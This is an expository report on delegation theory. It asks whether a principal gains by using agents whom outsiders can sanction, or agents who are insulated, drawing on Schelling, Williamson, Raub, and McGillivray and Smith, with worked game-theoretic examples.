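# Delegating to agents who can be punished by outsiders, and to agents who cannot

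## The choice between an exposed and an insulated agent

Delegation is when one person or body, the *principal*, hands a decision to another person or a system, the *agent*, to make on the principal's behalf. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied how a principal can get good decisions from an agent that has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. But many delegated decisions also affect other people, some of whom can punish the agent. Whether a principal should want them to have that power is a separate question, and it arises even when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants.

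Outsiders can punish some agents more than others. If a company officer lies about the company's finances while negotiating a supply contract, the supplier can sue the officer personally, and a prosecutor may bring charges. When a government sends an ambassador to negotiate abroad, the host state can send the ambassador home, but diplomatic immunity prevents it from prosecuting them. A retailer might instead let a software agent place orders and agree prices with other firms. The program owns nothing and no court can fine or imprison it, so a supplier who loses money because of what it does has to seek compensation from the retailer.

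An *outsider* is anyone, other than the principal and the agent, who is affected by the decision or can respond to it, such as the supplier or the host government. A *sanction* is a loss that an outsider or a court imposes in response to conduct, such as damages, a fine, a prison term or a refusal to deal with the person again. An agent is *exposed* if outsiders can impose sanctions on it personally, and *insulated* if they cannot. Insulation can come from a legal immunity, from the agent's nature, or from poverty. Lawyers call someone *judgment-proof* if they have too few reachable assets to pay a sanction. Most real agents fall between exposed and insulated. For example, expulsion does harm an ambassador, and an officer's savings may cover only a fraction of a large award.

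An *aligned* agent values outcomes as the principal does and, if exposed, also counts its own sanctions. Let u(x) be the value of outcome x to the principal and s(x) the sanction the agent expects for bringing x about. An insulated aligned agent maximises u(x), and an exposed one maximises u(x) − s(x). The principal judges the result by u(x) in both cases, because the sanction falls on the agent alone unless the principal has promised to pay it (an *indemnity*). Any difference between the two agents' choices therefore comes from s.

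### The ally principle

The usual advice on choosing a delegate is to pick the one whose preferences are closest to one's own. Political scientists call this the ally principle. A principal delegates largely because the agent knows more, for instance about how a policy will work in practice, and the closer the agent's goals are to the principal's, the more the agent will use that knowledge as the principal would.

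Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, studied how far results of this kind depend on modellers' usual assumptions. According to Jo's (2010) summary in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, they found that the ally principle holds when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. It fails when some candidates are more capable than others, or when they too are unsure what their policies will bring about. A legislature may then do better with a capable agent whose preferences differ from its own than with a less capable one who shares them.

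Jo adds an exception that arises even with fully informed agents. In her model, an agency consists of a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate sets a policy, and the boss can replace it only by spending time and effort. Suppose policies lie on a line, with the principal's ideal at 0 and the subordinate's at 1, and the boss finds overruling the subordinate as bad as accepting a policy 0.3 away from the boss's own ideal. A boss who shares the principal's ideal will accept any policy up to 0.3, so the subordinate, who knows this, chooses 0.3. The principal does better by appointing a boss who disagrees with it and whose ideal is −0.3. That boss will accept nothing above 0, so the subordinate chooses 0, the principal's ideal.

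The field evidence on the principle is thin. Researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want, so most test the principle indirectly, by asking whether legislatures delegate more when the same party controls the legislature and the executive. Jo reviewed these tests and found mixed results. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the post-war US Congress delegated less under divided government, but Volden found no such link in state welfare legislation between 1935 and 1996.

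The assumption that matters most for the choice between exposed and insulated agents is that the agent is biased, and none of these qualifications affects it. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador 2019) sets out the standard problem. A principal faces an informed but biased agent, cannot pay it according to results, and so chooses a set of permitted actions. A wider set lets the agent make more use of its information but also allows its bias to do more damage. If the agent had no bias, the principal could let it choose any action. The paper's example is the US Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, under which Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50 per cent from the 1934 level.

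In Bagwell and Amador's model, the foreign country's tariff follows mechanically from the one the president picks. They say they are leaving out *strategic delegation*, which means choosing or paying an agent so as to change how outsiders behave. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, which is to explain a division of labour inside one government, but the case for giving the agent a free hand depends on it. The principal's closest ally is the best delegate only if the principal has no commitment problem. That requires either that outsiders do not adjust their earlier conduct to what they expect the agent to do later, or that the principal has no reason to wish it could bind itself.

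### The commitment problem

Before a deal, a principal wants outsiders to believe that it will keep its word. Once they have delivered the goods, withdrawn the troops or lent the money, it may gain by breaking it. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009), a review of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on bargaining and deterrence, argues that if a promise is valuable to the person who makes it only because it influences someone else's choice, that person has no general reason to keep it after the choice has been made. The same holds for threats. Outsiders can foresee this, so they do not rely on the promise, and the principal loses a deal that it would have been glad to make and keep. A *commitment* is an arrangement made in advance that makes a later act credible even though whoever made it would by then prefer to act differently.

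Sending an aligned agent does not make the principal's promise more credible. The agent values outcomes as the principal does, so it will want to break the promise at the same moment and for the same reason. An outsider who distrusts the principal therefore has equal cause to distrust the agent.

One known remedy is to appoint an agent whose goals differ from the principal's. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, applied it to central banks. Once employers and workers have settled wages, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a central banker who shares society's goals is tempted to produce it. Wage setters foresee this and ask for higher wages, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff showed that society can do better with a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative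 to employment, than society does. But such a banker does too little for employment when a large supply shock hits, which is why Rogoff's ideal appointee puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

Exposing the agent to punishment by outsiders is another way to achieve the same end. It attaches a personal penalty to some outcomes without changing how the agent views the outcomes themselves. The penalty can also lead the agent away from what the principal will want later, which can help or hurt the principal.

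### A worked example

Myerson illustrates the commitment problem with a game in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, they get 30 each, and if both are aggressive, they get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, switching from friendly to aggressive raises a player's own payoff by 20 and lowers the other's by 30.

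Suppose a principal and an outsider play this game twice. The principal would like to promise to be friendly in the second round if the outsider is friendly in the first. If the outsider believed this, she would accept, because she would give up 20 in the first round to gain 30 in the second. The principal would also profit, gaining 30 in the first round and giving up 20 in the second. But by the second round, the principal already has its benefit and can gain nothing more by being friendly, so it would be aggressive. The outsider expects this, so both are aggressive in both rounds, and each earns a total of 40.

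We can extend Myerson's example by having the principal hand the second round to an aligned agent. If the agent is insulated, nothing changes, because it has the same gain of 20 from aggression and takes it. Suppose instead that a court will impose a sanction of 25 on the agent if and only if it breaks the promise. The sanction exceeds the gain, so the agent will keep the promise. The outsider is friendly and the principal aggressive in the first round, their positions reverse in the second, and each ends with 50.

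If the outsider herself can impose the sanction of 25 whenever she likes, she does not need to earn the agent's friendliness. She is aggressive in the first round, threatens to impose the sanction unless the agent is friendly in the second, and is aggressive again. If the agent believes her, it gives way because 25 is more than 20, which is the same reason it kept the promise before the court.

| Agent who plays the second round | Principal's total | Outsider's total | Sum |
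|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Exposed to a sanction for broken promises only | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Exposed to a sanction at the outsider's whim | 20 | 70 | 90 |

In both exposed cases, the agent does something in the second round that the principal would by then prefer it didn't do. This raises the principal's payoff by 10 before the court and reduces it by 20 under the outsider's threat. If the probability of facing the threat rather than the court is q, the principal's expected payoff is 50 − 30q with the exposed agent and 40 with the insulated one, so the exposed agent is better only when q is below one third. The threshold depends on these payoffs, but any principal choosing between an exposed and an insulated agent faces a comparison of this kind.

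In the bad case, the prospect of a *wrongful sanction*, one that falls on an agent who kept the promise or obeyed the rule, does harm even if the outsider never imposes it. Exposure gives the principal a useful commitment only when sanctions depend on what the agent did, and Myerson explains why nobody should assume that they do. Relying on the state to enforce contracts, he writes, merely raises the question of what commits its officials to punish people who break contracts and leave others alone. His answer is that officials have privileges they would lose if they neglected their duties. The court in the example is reasonably realistic when this is true, but if officials can sell their verdicts or bend to the powerful, exposure to the court may be little better than exposure to the outsider.

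### Whose sanctions, and whose interest

Most writing on delegation is about discipline by the principal, which differs from sanctions by outsiders. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, part of an economics textbook, lists ways that citizens, as principals, discipline elected leaders: salaries and prestige that make the job worth keeping, courts and a free press that monitor performance, and regular elections. These tools correct an agent whose aims differ from the principal's, but they also have drawbacks. CORE Econ notes, for example, that elected leaders tend to favour projects whose benefits voters will see before the next election.

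An aligned agent needs no such correction. The principal's discipline also does not solve the commitment problem by itself, because a principal that has gained from a broken promise has no wish to punish the agent who broke it, and is more likely to offer a bonus. The penalty has to come from someone who would still want to impose it after the principal has gained, or who has a duty to impose it.

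In this report, an insulated agent is one that outsiders cannot punish, whether or not the principal can. People usually call a central bank "insulated" in a different sense, meaning that politicians, the principal in this case, cannot dismiss its governor. A bank or a bondholder might still be able to sue that governor.

The principal's interest can also differ from society's. The last column of the table adds up what the principal and the outsider receive. An exposed agent controlled by the outsider gets the principal half of what an insulated agent would, yet the sum is higher, 90 against 80, because friendliness in this game gives the outsider more than it takes from the principal. A principal who cared only about its own total would be right to insist on an insulated agent in this case, even though a lawmaker who cared about the sum would be right to refuse one.

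Exposing agents to punishment can also benefit principals while harming the public. Two firms that fix prices would each like the other's sales manager to be personally punished for undercutting, since that threat would commit both firms to the cartel at their customers' expense. So whether a principal should choose an immune agent and whether the law should grant that immunity are separate questions.

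There are three main positions on whether a principal should choose an exposed or an insulated agent. The first is to choose the exposed agent, because outsiders will believe the promises of someone who would suffer for breaking them. The second is to choose the insulated agent, because outsiders cannot frighten it out of serving the principal and because it can carry out threats that an exposed agent would shrink from. The third is to penalise the principal instead, for example through *vicarious liability*, a principal's legal liability for its agent's wrongs. The argument is that the principal stands to gain from the broken promise and can be made to weigh that gain against a penalty, even if no one can punish the agent.

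## Why an agent who can be punished can make credible promises

The case for an agent who can be punished goes back to a remark about company law in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956). Textbooks say that a corporation has the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. Schelling explained that a party needs the second right in order to borrow money, sign contracts or do business with anyone it might harm, and he called it "the power to accept a commitment". A lawsuit is a burden to the company being sued, but if the company could not be sued, the other party might never have done business with it.

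Some people lose out because they cannot make a credible promise. A contractor with no assets, in a country that does not imprison debtors, has nothing to lose in court, so a customer may not hire him on terms that both would like. Schelling's most extreme case is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to go to the police, but both know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper.

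People do use this device. In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) argue that criminals and politicians in joint ventures that require trust make themselves trustworthy by showing their partners evidence of their own norm breaking, because the partners could then denounce them. Enforcing the arrangement takes the partners little effort, because the police or the voters, who know nothing about it, would do the punishing.

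An agent can supply this vulnerability when the principal lacks it. Schelling noticed that bargaining through an agent changes what a party can commit to. The agent may have instructions that the principal cannot change in time, as when a buyer's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent may also have incentives that the principal does not. A driver who settles a claim after an accident has little reason to go to court, but the driver's insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases.

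An exposed agent makes the principal's promise credible only if the agent has something to lose that the principal does not, and the principal cannot take the decision back when the promise is due. If the principal could take it back, it could dismiss the agent and break the promise itself, so a sensible outsider would look only at the principal's incentives. The arrangement is most useful to a principal that outsiders cannot easily sue, such as a foreign government, because a principal within reach of the courts could agree to face a penalty itself instead.

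### Hostages in trade

A *hostage* is something of value that its owner forfeits by breaking a promise. Rulers once exchanged relatives as hostages. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to ordinary commerce and distinguished credible commitments from credible threats, whose theory was better known. Both tend to involve irreversible, specialised investments, but firms make commitments to each other to protect a relationship, whereas one side makes a threat to pre-empt the other. Williamson thought commitments generally serve efficiency and pre-emptive investments are commonly antisocial.

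Williamson's main example in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) is a supplier choosing how to make a product. Specialised equipment lowers production costs but loses much of its value if the buyer cancels, whereas general-purpose equipment remains useful. He argues that a buyer who posts a hostage gives the supplier a reason to invest in the specialised equipment and charge a low price. A buyer who refuses must either pay more to cover the supplier's risk or accept goods made at higher cost with general-purpose equipment.

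Two customers who order the same quantity may therefore pay different prices. The US Robinson-Patman Act, as courts had read it, allowed a large buyer a discount only if the quantity lowered the seller's costs or the seller was matching a competitor's price. Williamson objected that this left out the buyer's commitment. He argued that a buyer who can be punished for cancelling gets the discount because it is a safer customer.

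The buyer in this example chooses to post the hostage, but franchise contracts seem to impose one on the franchisee. A franchisee can save money by lowering its outlet's quality, while much of the harm falls on the chain's other outlets, because travelling customers judge the whole brand. The economist Benjamin Klein, whom Williamson quotes, suggested that the franchisor should rent the outlet's land to the franchisee on a short lease. If the franchisor then ends the franchise, the franchisee has to move and loses any investment it cannot recover.

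Williamson argues that franchisees might want this arrangement themselves. He imagines an inventor who sells exclusive territories and keeps no stake in the business. Once travelling customers appear, every outlet has an incentive to cut corners, and the value of all the territories falls. The franchisees would then have good reason to hire an inspector and require each other to post hostages. Williamson adds that termination is a credible threat only if the franchisee would suffer a capital loss. A franchisee that could sell the outlet to the highest bidder when it left might lose very little.

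Much of this evidence consists of contracts that fit the theory. For example, Goldberg and Erickson studied a producer who sold coke to a processing firm at about a quarter of the market price and also owned the land under the firm's plant. They conjectured that the rent was above the market rate and that the contract gave the firm a strong reason to keep honoring it. This is plausible, but they inferred the high rent from the low price of the coke, so the case illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it.

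Hostages can also fail to secure a promise. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes how John Marshal gave King Stephen of England his son William as security for an agreement, then used the delay to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to John, and he could not bring himself to kill the boy. The threat of punishing an agent can likewise fail if the agent cares little about the sanction or if nobody is willing to impose it.

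### A one-shot game

The game below is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The parties deal only once, which rules out the prospect of future business as a reason for the agent to keep a promise. An outsider decides whether to make a deal with the principal, and the principal's agent later decides whether to honour it. The principal gets 0 if there is no deal, b = 10 if the agent honours the deal, and b + g = 16 if the agent breaks it, where g = 6 is the gain from breach. The outsider does best if the agent honours the deal and worst if the agent breaks it.

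An aligned agent who is insulated from punishment would break the deal, because breaking it gives the principal 16 and keeping it gives the principal 10. The outsider expects this and stays out, so the principal gets 0. The principal would have got 10 if the agent had been less faithful to the principal's interests when deciding whether to keep the deal.

Now suppose the agent is exposed. It suffers a sanction s with probability p if it breaks the deal and with probability q if it honours it, so q is the probability of a wrongful sanction. The agent expects b − qs from honouring the deal and b + g − ps from breaking it, and it therefore honours the deal if

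(p − q)s ≥ g.

The difference between the two probabilities deters the agent from breaking its promise. If p and q are equal, the agent expects the same punishment whether or not it keeps the promise, so even an enormous sanction gives it no reason to do so.

The principal pays for the agent's exposure through the agent's wage. Suppose the wage is flat, meaning that it does not depend on what the agent does, and that an equally good colleague could take the job instead. The deal, which the agent values, would then go ahead without it, so the agent will accept only if the wage covers the expected wrongful sanction, qs. (An agent with no substitute might work for less out of devotion, but it would then bear the loss itself.) The smallest sanction that keeps the agent honest is g/(p − q), so the wage must be at least

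qg/(p − q).

Exposure is worth having if b exceeds this amount. The table shows the result when half of all breaches lead to a sanction (p = 0.5).

| Probability of a wrongful sanction, q | Smallest sufficient sanction, s | Wage cost | Principal's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 9.33 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.3125 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 24 | −14 |

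The principal keeps almost all the value of the deal when q = 0.05 and breaks even when q = 0.3125. When q = 0.4, the wage would cost more than the deal is worth, so the principal does better with no deal. The cost rises steeply with q because honest agents are sanctioned more often and each sanction has to be larger to preserve the difference between honesty and breach.

The wage cost can also be written as g/(p/q − 1), so it depends on the ratio of p to q. Exposure to punishment is worthwhile in this game if a sanction is more than 1.6 times as likely after a breach as after an honoured deal. A competent court should meet that threshold in a clear dispute, but the threshold rises with the gain from breach. If the gain were 60 instead of 6, a sanction would have to be more than seven times as likely after a breach as after an honoured deal.

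The wage cost depends only on the ratio of p to q, so enforcement can be rare without costing the principal more. Suppose a court punishes one breach in 20 and one honest agent in 200. The ratio is ten to one, the same as when p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, so the wage cost is again 0.67. But the sanction now has to be 133.3 instead of 13.3. If the agent has only 50 in savings to lose, breaking the deal adds just 2.25 to its expected loss, far less than the gain of 6, so the agent breaks it.

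The results therefore depend on the agent being able to pay the whole sanction, which a judgment-proof agent cannot do. Prison can sometimes replace payment, so Schelling's contractor was unable to make a credible promise only because he had no money and the law prohibited imprisoning debtors.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average loss and is indifferent between losing 1 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. Most people dislike large losses more than a risk-neutral agent would, so a smaller sanction is enough to deter them, but they also want more than the average loss as compensation for bearing the risk.

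Suppose the agent values a gain or loss of x at 10(1 − e^(−x/10)). A loss of 10 then hurts it as much as a loss of 17.2 would hurt a risk-neutral agent, and a gain of 10 is worth only 6.3. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the smallest sufficient sanction is 8.9, compared with 13.3 for a risk-neutral agent, and the wage is 0.69 instead of 0.67. If the law fixes the sanction at 13.3, the wage rises to 1.31. Risk aversion matters more when errors are common. Even if the law can adjust the sanction, the break-even value of q falls from 0.3125 to about 0.257.

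### How large the sanction should be

The principal can accept only a limited sanction, because honest agents are sometimes sanctioned by mistake and the principal must compensate them for that risk. If honest agents were never sanctioned, the principal could safely accept a sanction of any size. The sanction must be at least g/(p − q) to keep the agent honest and at most b/q to leave the principal a profit. When p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, any sanction from 13.3 to 200 works. If q rises to 0.3, the range narrows to between 30 and 33.3, and at q = 0.4 no sanction works.

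A more general model has the same two limits. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) starts from the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then honours or abuses that trust. Raub lets the second player post a hostage beforehand. In the simplest version, the player always loses the hostage after abusing trust and never loses it otherwise, so the hostage deters abuse if it is worth more than the gain from abuse. With the numbers above, anything worth more than 6 would be enough.

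This version implies that people would stake things of almost unlimited value, which Raub considers implausible. He therefore extends the model so that things can go wrong even when the second player has kept faith, and that player still loses the hostage. The stake has an upper limit only when this can happen. Raub's example is a firm that trains an employee and makes them promise to repay the cost if they leave early. Such contracts typically require the employee to repay only part of the cost. An employee who might have to leave because of illness has good reason to refuse a larger stake.

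Wrongful sanctions can arise from promises that are hard to verify, as well as from courts. Schelling observes that if a government promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure its effort. The parties have to tie the bargain to something visible, such as a specified rise in exports, which also depends on events outside the government's control. An employer who cannot catch a thief may treat a certain amount of missing stock as proof of theft, or punish all the employees for what one of them did. Under rules like these, people can be punished even though they kept their promises.

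A principal can therefore lower q by choosing what its agent promises. If an agent promises to deliver 100 tonnes of steel on 1 May, a court can check whether the steel arrived. If an agent promises its best efforts to get a treaty through a hostile parliament, an honest failure may look the same as a betrayal. An exposed agent is much more useful for the steel contract than for the treaty, and few people would accept personal liability for the treaty unless they were paid a great deal.

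A hostage can also be lost by accident. In *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, Hübert and Little (2021) model a political leader who threatens to release compromising information about a subordinate in order to get honest reports. The principal makes the threat here, not an outsider, but the result is similar. The threat can improve communication and leave both of them better off, but the information may leak accidentally. In this model, unlike in the one-shot game, an organisation may also suffer if everyone knows it relies on such threats, even if nothing leaks.

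### Damages, fines and signals

A sanction can compensate the outsider as well as deter the agent if the agent has to pay her damages. This matters when deals can fail through bad luck. In Raub's extended model, a hostage that only binds the other player is enough if such failures are rare, but if they are likely, the hostage must also be worth something to the person deciding whether to trust. For example, a supplier who worries that an honest customer may go bankrupt will want security she can sell, since a prison sentence for the customer's negotiator would do little to compensate her.

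But an outsider who would receive damages has a reason to claim falsely that the agent broke its promise. Damages can thus raise q even as they reassure the outsider, and she may threaten to make a false claim. Raub discusses hostages that avoid this problem, such as a house that an employee buys near a new job. The employee will lose money by leaving, but the employer gains nothing directly from that loss. A fine payable to the state or the loss of a professional licence also punishes an exposed agent without directly benefiting the outsider.

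Even this kind of hostage can leave its owner open to exploitation. After the employee has moved, the employer may go back on informal promises about training or working conditions, knowing that the employee would find it hard to leave. Raub mentions reciprocal hostages as a remedy when both sides could behave badly. In a delegated deal, the outsider's representative would also have something to lose.

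Accepting exposure may also reveal whether an agent is reliable. Moving close to the job weakens the bargaining position of employees who expect outside offers, but not of those who don't. In Raub's model, the employer can therefore learn from the move which kind of employee she has hired. The signal works only if posting the hostage, in this case by moving, is less of a burden for the reliable type.

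The same reasoning applies to a principal choosing an agent. If a candidate knows that the principal plans to press them to break a promise, they may demand a large payment before accepting personal liability. An honest principal can then hire an agent who can be punished for less, and outsiders can infer something about the principal's plans from the appointment. If both kinds of principal would pay the same wage, outsiders learn nothing about those plans from the appointment, although the threat of a sanction can still hold the agent to the promise.

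### Experiments with hostages

Laboratory experiments support the claim that people cooperate more when they can make themselves punishable. In *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, subjects could make themselves more vulnerable, so that punishment by the other player would be more effective.

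The experiment compared two ways for players to set their own vulnerability. In the "Leap" version, they chose it in one step. In the "Gradual" version, they raised it in steps and could make each step depend on what the other player had done. Players learned to cooperate only when one of these options was available. Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues also found that players aiming for cooperation chose higher vulnerability in the Gradual version than in the Leap version, and that mutual cooperation was more common there.

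This gives some support to the first position, because the subjects chose to be punishable and the punisher was the other player rather than a neutral court. But each player could also make the other vulnerable to retaliation by waiting for a matching step. An agent is in a weaker position when the outsider who can punish her risks nothing, so the results support making both sides punishable more clearly than making only one side punishable.

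Other experiments suggest that people care a good deal about compensation. Raub cites work on the Trust Game and the prisoner's dilemma by Raub and Keren (1993), Snijders (1996), and Snijders and Buskens (2001). He reports that a hostage has a strong effect on trust and cooperation when it compensates the player whose trust is abused. In the simplest hostage model, compensation should not matter, because a sufficiently valuable hostage already guarantees good behaviour. One explanation is that subjects do not fully trust the other player to respond to incentives and want some protection in case that player doesn't. If outsiders think the same way, an agent who can pay damages will reassure them more than one who can only be fined.

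The players in these hostage experiments put up their own stakes to back their promises, but an aligned agent risks its own money when the gain goes mainly to someone else. It might find a breach easier to justify because it is acting for another person, or it might be less willing to take a loss for that person. The experiments show that people can support cooperation by making themselves vulnerable, but not how large a sanction an agent would need.

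There is better evidence that a delegate's incentives matter more than a reputation for good character. In *Do you trust?*, Snijders and Keren (2001) compared the effects of people's dispositions, their expectations about the other player and the situation. Disposition played a minor role, while the payoffs and structure of the game had by far the strongest influence on both trusting and honouring trust. Players also more readily trusted people who looked trustworthy, but those people behaved no better than others. A supplier deciding whether to believe a company's negotiator would do better to consider what the negotiator would lose by lying than whether he looks honest.

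## A repeated-game model of punishing the representative

Governments often make agreements that no court can enforce, but they can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) ask what happens when a government refuses to deal with the leader who broke an agreement rather than with the leader's whole country. In their model, a country's citizens are the principal and its leader is their agent. The leader is aligned with the citizens, wanting the same international outcomes, but also values being in office and so has something personal to lose.

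The idea comes from the American diplomatic habit of distinguishing a country's people from its leaders. In March 1999, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, President Clinton said the United States had no quarrel with the Yugoslav people and was acting against their leadership. Although the bombs land in the same country either way, McGillivray and Smith argue that this distinction gives citizens a reason to act, because they can end the punishment by changing their leader.

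### Punishing the whole country

The model builds on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two countries choose whether to cooperate or defect. A country that defects while the other cooperates gets T, the temptation payoff, and the other country gets S. If both cooperate they get R each, and if both defect they get P each, with T > R > P > S. McGillivray and Smith use T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. In a single period, each country does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

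Countries that expect to meet again can threaten to stop cooperating. Under the harshest such threat, the *grim trigger*, a country cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. If δ is 0.7, a country values a dollar next period as much as 70 cents now.

Permanent cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A country that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

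δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, δ must be at least 0.5. A country with δ = 0.4 would get 5 by cooperating and 5.33 by cheating, so its partner cannot trust it. Both then defect from the start and get 3.33 each.

The grim trigger has other weaknesses. One misunderstanding can end cooperation permanently. Also, once the punishment begins, both countries would gain by calling it off, and if they expect to do so, the threat won't deter either of them.

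### Punishing only the leader

McGillivray and Smith extend this game by giving leaders a benefit ψ for each period in office and letting citizens replace their leader at the end of each period, which lowers the citizens' payoff by K. A leader cooperates unless either current leader has cheated before, meaning defected while the other side cooperated. Citizens dismiss a leader who has cheated, and foreigners treat the successor as having a clean record.

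A leader who always cooperates gets (R + ψ)/(1 − δ). One who cheats gets T + ψ in that period and then loses office. But the former leader still shares in the country's gains when the successor restores cooperation, so cheating is worth T + ψ + δR/(1 − δ) in total. The leader will cooperate if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + ψ − R).

This condition is equivalent to δψ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, which means that the leader's future in office must be worth at least as much as the gain from cheating. The agent in the one-shot promise made the same comparison, but weighed the gain against a court's sanction instead of the loss of office.

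If ψ = 3, a value chosen here for illustration, the required δ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. McGillivray and Smith use ψ = 10 in their example, which lowers the required δ to 1/11, or about 0.09.

The threat also requires citizens to be willing to dismiss the leader. If they keep a cheat, they get P in every later period, worth δP/(1 − δ). If they replace the cheat, they pay K and get R in every later period, worth δR/(1 − δ) − K. They will therefore replace the leader if

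K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

McGillivray and Smith call leaders *accountable* if the cost of removing them is below this limit.

| Patience, δ | Does punishing the country sustain cooperation? | Does punishing the leader sustain it, if ψ = 3? | Largest K citizens will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | No | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | No | Yes, just | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | No | Yes | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Yes, just | Yes | 1.00 |

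At δ = 0.4, citizens get 5 if both countries have leaders whom foreigners can target and citizens can remove at little loss, compared with 3.33 without such leaders. They gain because the leader has a reason to keep agreements that citizens would prefer to break. Suppose citizens lose K = 0.2 by removing him. If he cheated and they dismissed him at once, they would get 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 in that period instead of 3, and cooperation would resume in the next. They would therefore like him to cheat, but he refuses because he knows that they would then dismiss him.

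The citizens may be pleased with the breach because they profit from it. They dismiss the leader only because foreigners will not deal with him.

Citizens could try to get around this by promising to compensate the leader for losing office. McGillivray and Smith argue that citizens would have trouble committing to pay a former leader, and that foreigners who expected such a payment would not cooperate in the first place.

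### How much the leader must value office

Punishing the leader works better than punishing the country only if ψ is greater than R − P, and R − P is 1 in the example. If ψ were 0.5, the required δ would be 0.67, higher than under the ordinary grim trigger, because foreigners would be sparing the country and taking from the leader something he hardly values. An agent who cared only about the country's payoffs would cheat under this punishment at any δ below 1.

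McGillivray and Smith think that politicians nearly always value office enough, and this seems reasonable for heads of government. But their conclusion that leader-specific punishments never do worse than punishing the country holds only if foreigners can go back to punishing the country when a leader doesn't mind leaving office. People outside politics may also be less likely to value their positions enough. McGillivray and Smith say that their theory applies equally to firms, but a purchasing manager who is about to retire may have little to lose by being removed.

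When office is very valuable, the cost of removal can become the tighter limit on cooperation. At δ = 1/11, the leader in McGillivray and Smith's example would be just willing to cooperate, but equally impatient citizens would remove a cheat only if the cost of removal were at most 0.1. A high ψ therefore makes cooperation possible between very impatient countries only if that cost is close to zero.

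Cooperation is harder to sustain under either arrangement when the temptation to defect is unusually large. McGillivray and Smith consider a period in which the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 10, which raises the δ required under the ordinary grim trigger to 0.875. For a targeted leader, the required δ is 0.7 if ψ = 3 and about 0.41 if ψ = 10. A leader who values office highly is thus more likely to keep an agreement in the period when breaking it would pay best.

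### Leaders who are hard to remove

If K is above the limit, citizens keep a leader who cheats. He receives ψ whether or not he cheats, so ψ doesn't affect his choice, and he cooperates only if δ is at least 0.5, as under the ordinary grim trigger. Cooperation requires both leaders to be trustworthy, so the higher threshold applies to the pair if even one leader is entrenched. A country therefore gains nothing from having an accountable leader when it deals with a dictator.

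Relations with an entrenched leader can also stay bad for years after a breach. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered monetary and trade support to his son Abdullah. McGillivray and Smith see few, if any, substantial policy changes under Abdullah, and suggest that the change of ruler reset relations. The case fits the model well, but the Gulf states may also have been trying to keep Jordan stable during the succession.

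The punishment is also more believable when leaders are easy to remove. If citizens replace a cheat at once, the foreign country gets R from the successor in the next period, so it has nothing to gain by forgiving the cheat. If the cheat stays in office, the foreign country loses R − P in every period that it keeps punishing, and may eventually forgive him or her.

Citizens must also know that a new leader would end the punishment. If they expect sanctions to continue under any leader, they have no reason to make the sacrifices needed to remove the current one. Smith (1999), in *Personalizing Crises*, argues that leader-specific threats require a bold and open declaration, and complains that American policy lacked one.

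### Audience costs

In political science, an *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. James Fearon developed the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) to explain how governments in a crisis convince each other that they are serious. A leader's public threat against another country is more convincing when backing down would do the leader more damage at home. Fearon argued that audience costs give democracies an advantage in signalling their intentions.

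McGillivray and Smith apply audience costs to promises and try to explain where these costs come from. They object that most accounts do not show why citizens would punish a leader for a breach that benefits them. In their model, citizens have a practical reason to remove such a leader, because he has become useless as a negotiator.

This explanation fits broken agreements better than empty threats. A leader who threatens war and then backs down has not cheated the other country, which may be relieved and happy to deal with him. Foreigners might stop believing him, and citizens might then want a more credible leader, but explaining that requires a model other than the prisoner's dilemma.

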